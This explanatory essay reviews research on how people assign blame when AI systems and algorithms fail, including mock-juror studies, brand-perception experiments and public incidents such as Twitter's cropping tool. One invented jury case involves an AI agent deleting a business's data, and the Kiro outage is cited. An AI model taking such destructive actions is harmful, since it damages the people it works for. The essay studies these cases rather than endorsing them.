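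In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that gave instructions and a tool that carried them out. The user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had made the same harmless request. This comes close to showing that a more technical description can change who gets the blame. But the researchers recruited the groups for separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the drop.

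### When a company blames its algorithm

Companies may be judged less harshly when they attribute a mistake to software. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments in which some participants were told that an algorithm had caused a company's error and others that a person had. One experiment used a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles over faulty cruise control. Its 251 participants rated the brand at 4.59 on average if an algorithm was at fault and 4.17 if employees were, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Srinivasan and Abi suggest that people see less of a mind in an algorithm and so hold it less responsible.

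In another experiment, 157 people could donate part of their 150-cent payment through an electronics retailer that had supposedly run a charity advertisement calling Covid-19 the "Chinese Virus". Those told that an algorithm had designed the advertisement gave an average of 21 cents, compared with 8 cents among those told that managers had. Both groups mostly thought that a human had caused the error, rating this at 5.8 out of 7 in the algorithm group and 6.3 in the manager group. This small difference in beliefs about the cause makes the large gap in donations harder to explain.

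The advantage a brand had when an algorithm made an error instead of a person disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human. In an experiment with 372 people, an investment firm's brand scored 4.25 after an error by a "financial algorithm program", 3.74 when the program was called Charles and 3.63 when a financial manager made the error. Describing Twitter's software as machine learning that learns from past data had a similar effect on another 310 people.

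Claude and Grok have names and learned from data, so blaming them might protect a company no better than blaming an employee. This extrapolates from experiments that predate ChatGPT. Participants in those experiments were also told the cause as a fact, whereas the public usually hears it from a company with a stake in the explanation. People who suspect an excuse may react worse to "the algorithm did it" than the participants did.

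### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

An American court cannot find an AI system at fault, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, examined where jurors might put the blame instead. Their 199 American mock jurors each judged two of four invented cases, one of which involved an AI agent that deleted a business's data. Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 69 assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

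In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants each initially assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

| Participant's second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

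If the victim had lost $100,000 in a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the victim would recover $90,000 under the first answer and $75,000 under the last.

When people divided the blame again with the AI off the list, some of its share went to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. This figure assumes that the company should take on all of its AI's blame, so it includes people who merely scaled up the remaining shares. The victim or user received more blame than proportional scaling would give them in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that people were shifting blame towards the victim or user. Even that may be too high, because no comparison group divided the blame a second time with the AI still on the list, and some people may have changed their minds.

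Nguyen and colleagues also taught some participants rules under which a small change in the fault they assigned could cancel the victim's compensation or make the company liable for all of it. The participants rarely moved their answers across these thresholds, and those who did gave other reasons. This suggests that most people's judgements of fault don't depend heavily on the financial result, at least when they work alone from a short written summary instead of deliberating together as a real jury does.

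### Labels, courts and repairs

Together, these experiments show that readers' judgements depend on how a story presents the people and machines in it. Rewording the sentences had a fairly small effect in Germany. Adding facts about the road, or a developer who had neglected safety, had a larger effect. None of the experiments gave people the same AI failure under the labels "bug", "user error", "edge case" and "design choice".

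A better test would use one incident and vary the label and the facts separately. For example, readers would get a story about the Kiro outage that called it either "user error" or a "design choice", and half of each group would also learn that the engineer had not needed a second person's approval. If that fact shifted blame more than the label did, companies could influence blame more by withholding information than by choosing their words.

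The studies also do not show whether labels affect verdicts, regulation or repairs. Jurors hear lawyers challenge a company's explanation, regulators can demand documents, and engineers can often check the logs. In several earlier cases, the label did not determine what happened next. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error but still made peer review mandatory, and Tesla recalled about two million cars even though it had blamed its drivers. Labels may have more influence earlier, when people decide whether to sue or open an investigation, but these experiments did not measure that.

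### Blaming the AI as a useful signal

Most of this research treats blaming the machine as a mistake to correct. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that such blame can also be informative. They agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible and that companies can use it to avoid responsibility. But they think scholars who dismiss this blame as scapegoating lose evidence about where an arrangement of people and machines failed.

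Three kinds of complaint about AI failures may point to different problems. When people say they don't understand how a system works, the problem may be a lack of transparency. If they say they could not overrule it, the design may have taken too much authority away from people. If they condemn the result as unacceptable, this suggests that the system has broken a moral or safety norm, which a technical repair may not be enough to address.

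The main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved, knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate, and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Anger at the algorithm would at least lead an investigator to the people who decided how to use it.

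Claude's faults in 2025 support a modest version of this argument, because users' complaints helped Anthropic find the faults even though many users guessed the wrong cause.

Killoran and Park also want to use the type of blame to help find the cause of a failure. They don't test whether their three categories can do this, and the experiments give some reason to doubt it. Awad's participants blamed a machine less for the same mistake when a person was also in the car, and Srinivasan and Abi's participants judged a company more harshly when its algorithm had a name. A count of complaints would therefore partly measure how the company had presented its product. Killoran and Park describe the link between kinds of blame and legal outcomes as an emerging research agenda.

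*AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) focuses more on how blame becomes public and forces a company to act. Its example is Twitter's picture-cropping tool. In September 2020 a user posted two tall images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, so that the cropped preview could include only one of them. It showed McConnell both times. Other people repeated the test with their own pictures, including some of characters from *The Simpsons*.

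Shaffer Shane argues that people make AI incidents, rather than simply find them, by turning a private annoyance into something others can see and care about. In this case, the user had devised a test that anyone could copy, and journalists could reprint screenshots that needed no further explanation. Shaffer Shane wants researchers to study past incidents in the same way, to learn which kinds of public trouble lead companies to change their systems.

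The posts called the algorithm racist, which blamed the software rather than the company that had chosen it. Two images were also weak evidence of a general bias, although Twitter's later audit did find such a bias. Still, the accusation led Twitter to abandon the tool and reconsider its own design choice. It concluded that it had been wrong to let any algorithm decide whose face people would see.

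This is one successful case, and Twitter could remove the tool without losing much. The public could also test the tool for free, while nobody outside Amazon could run similar tests on the Kiro outage.
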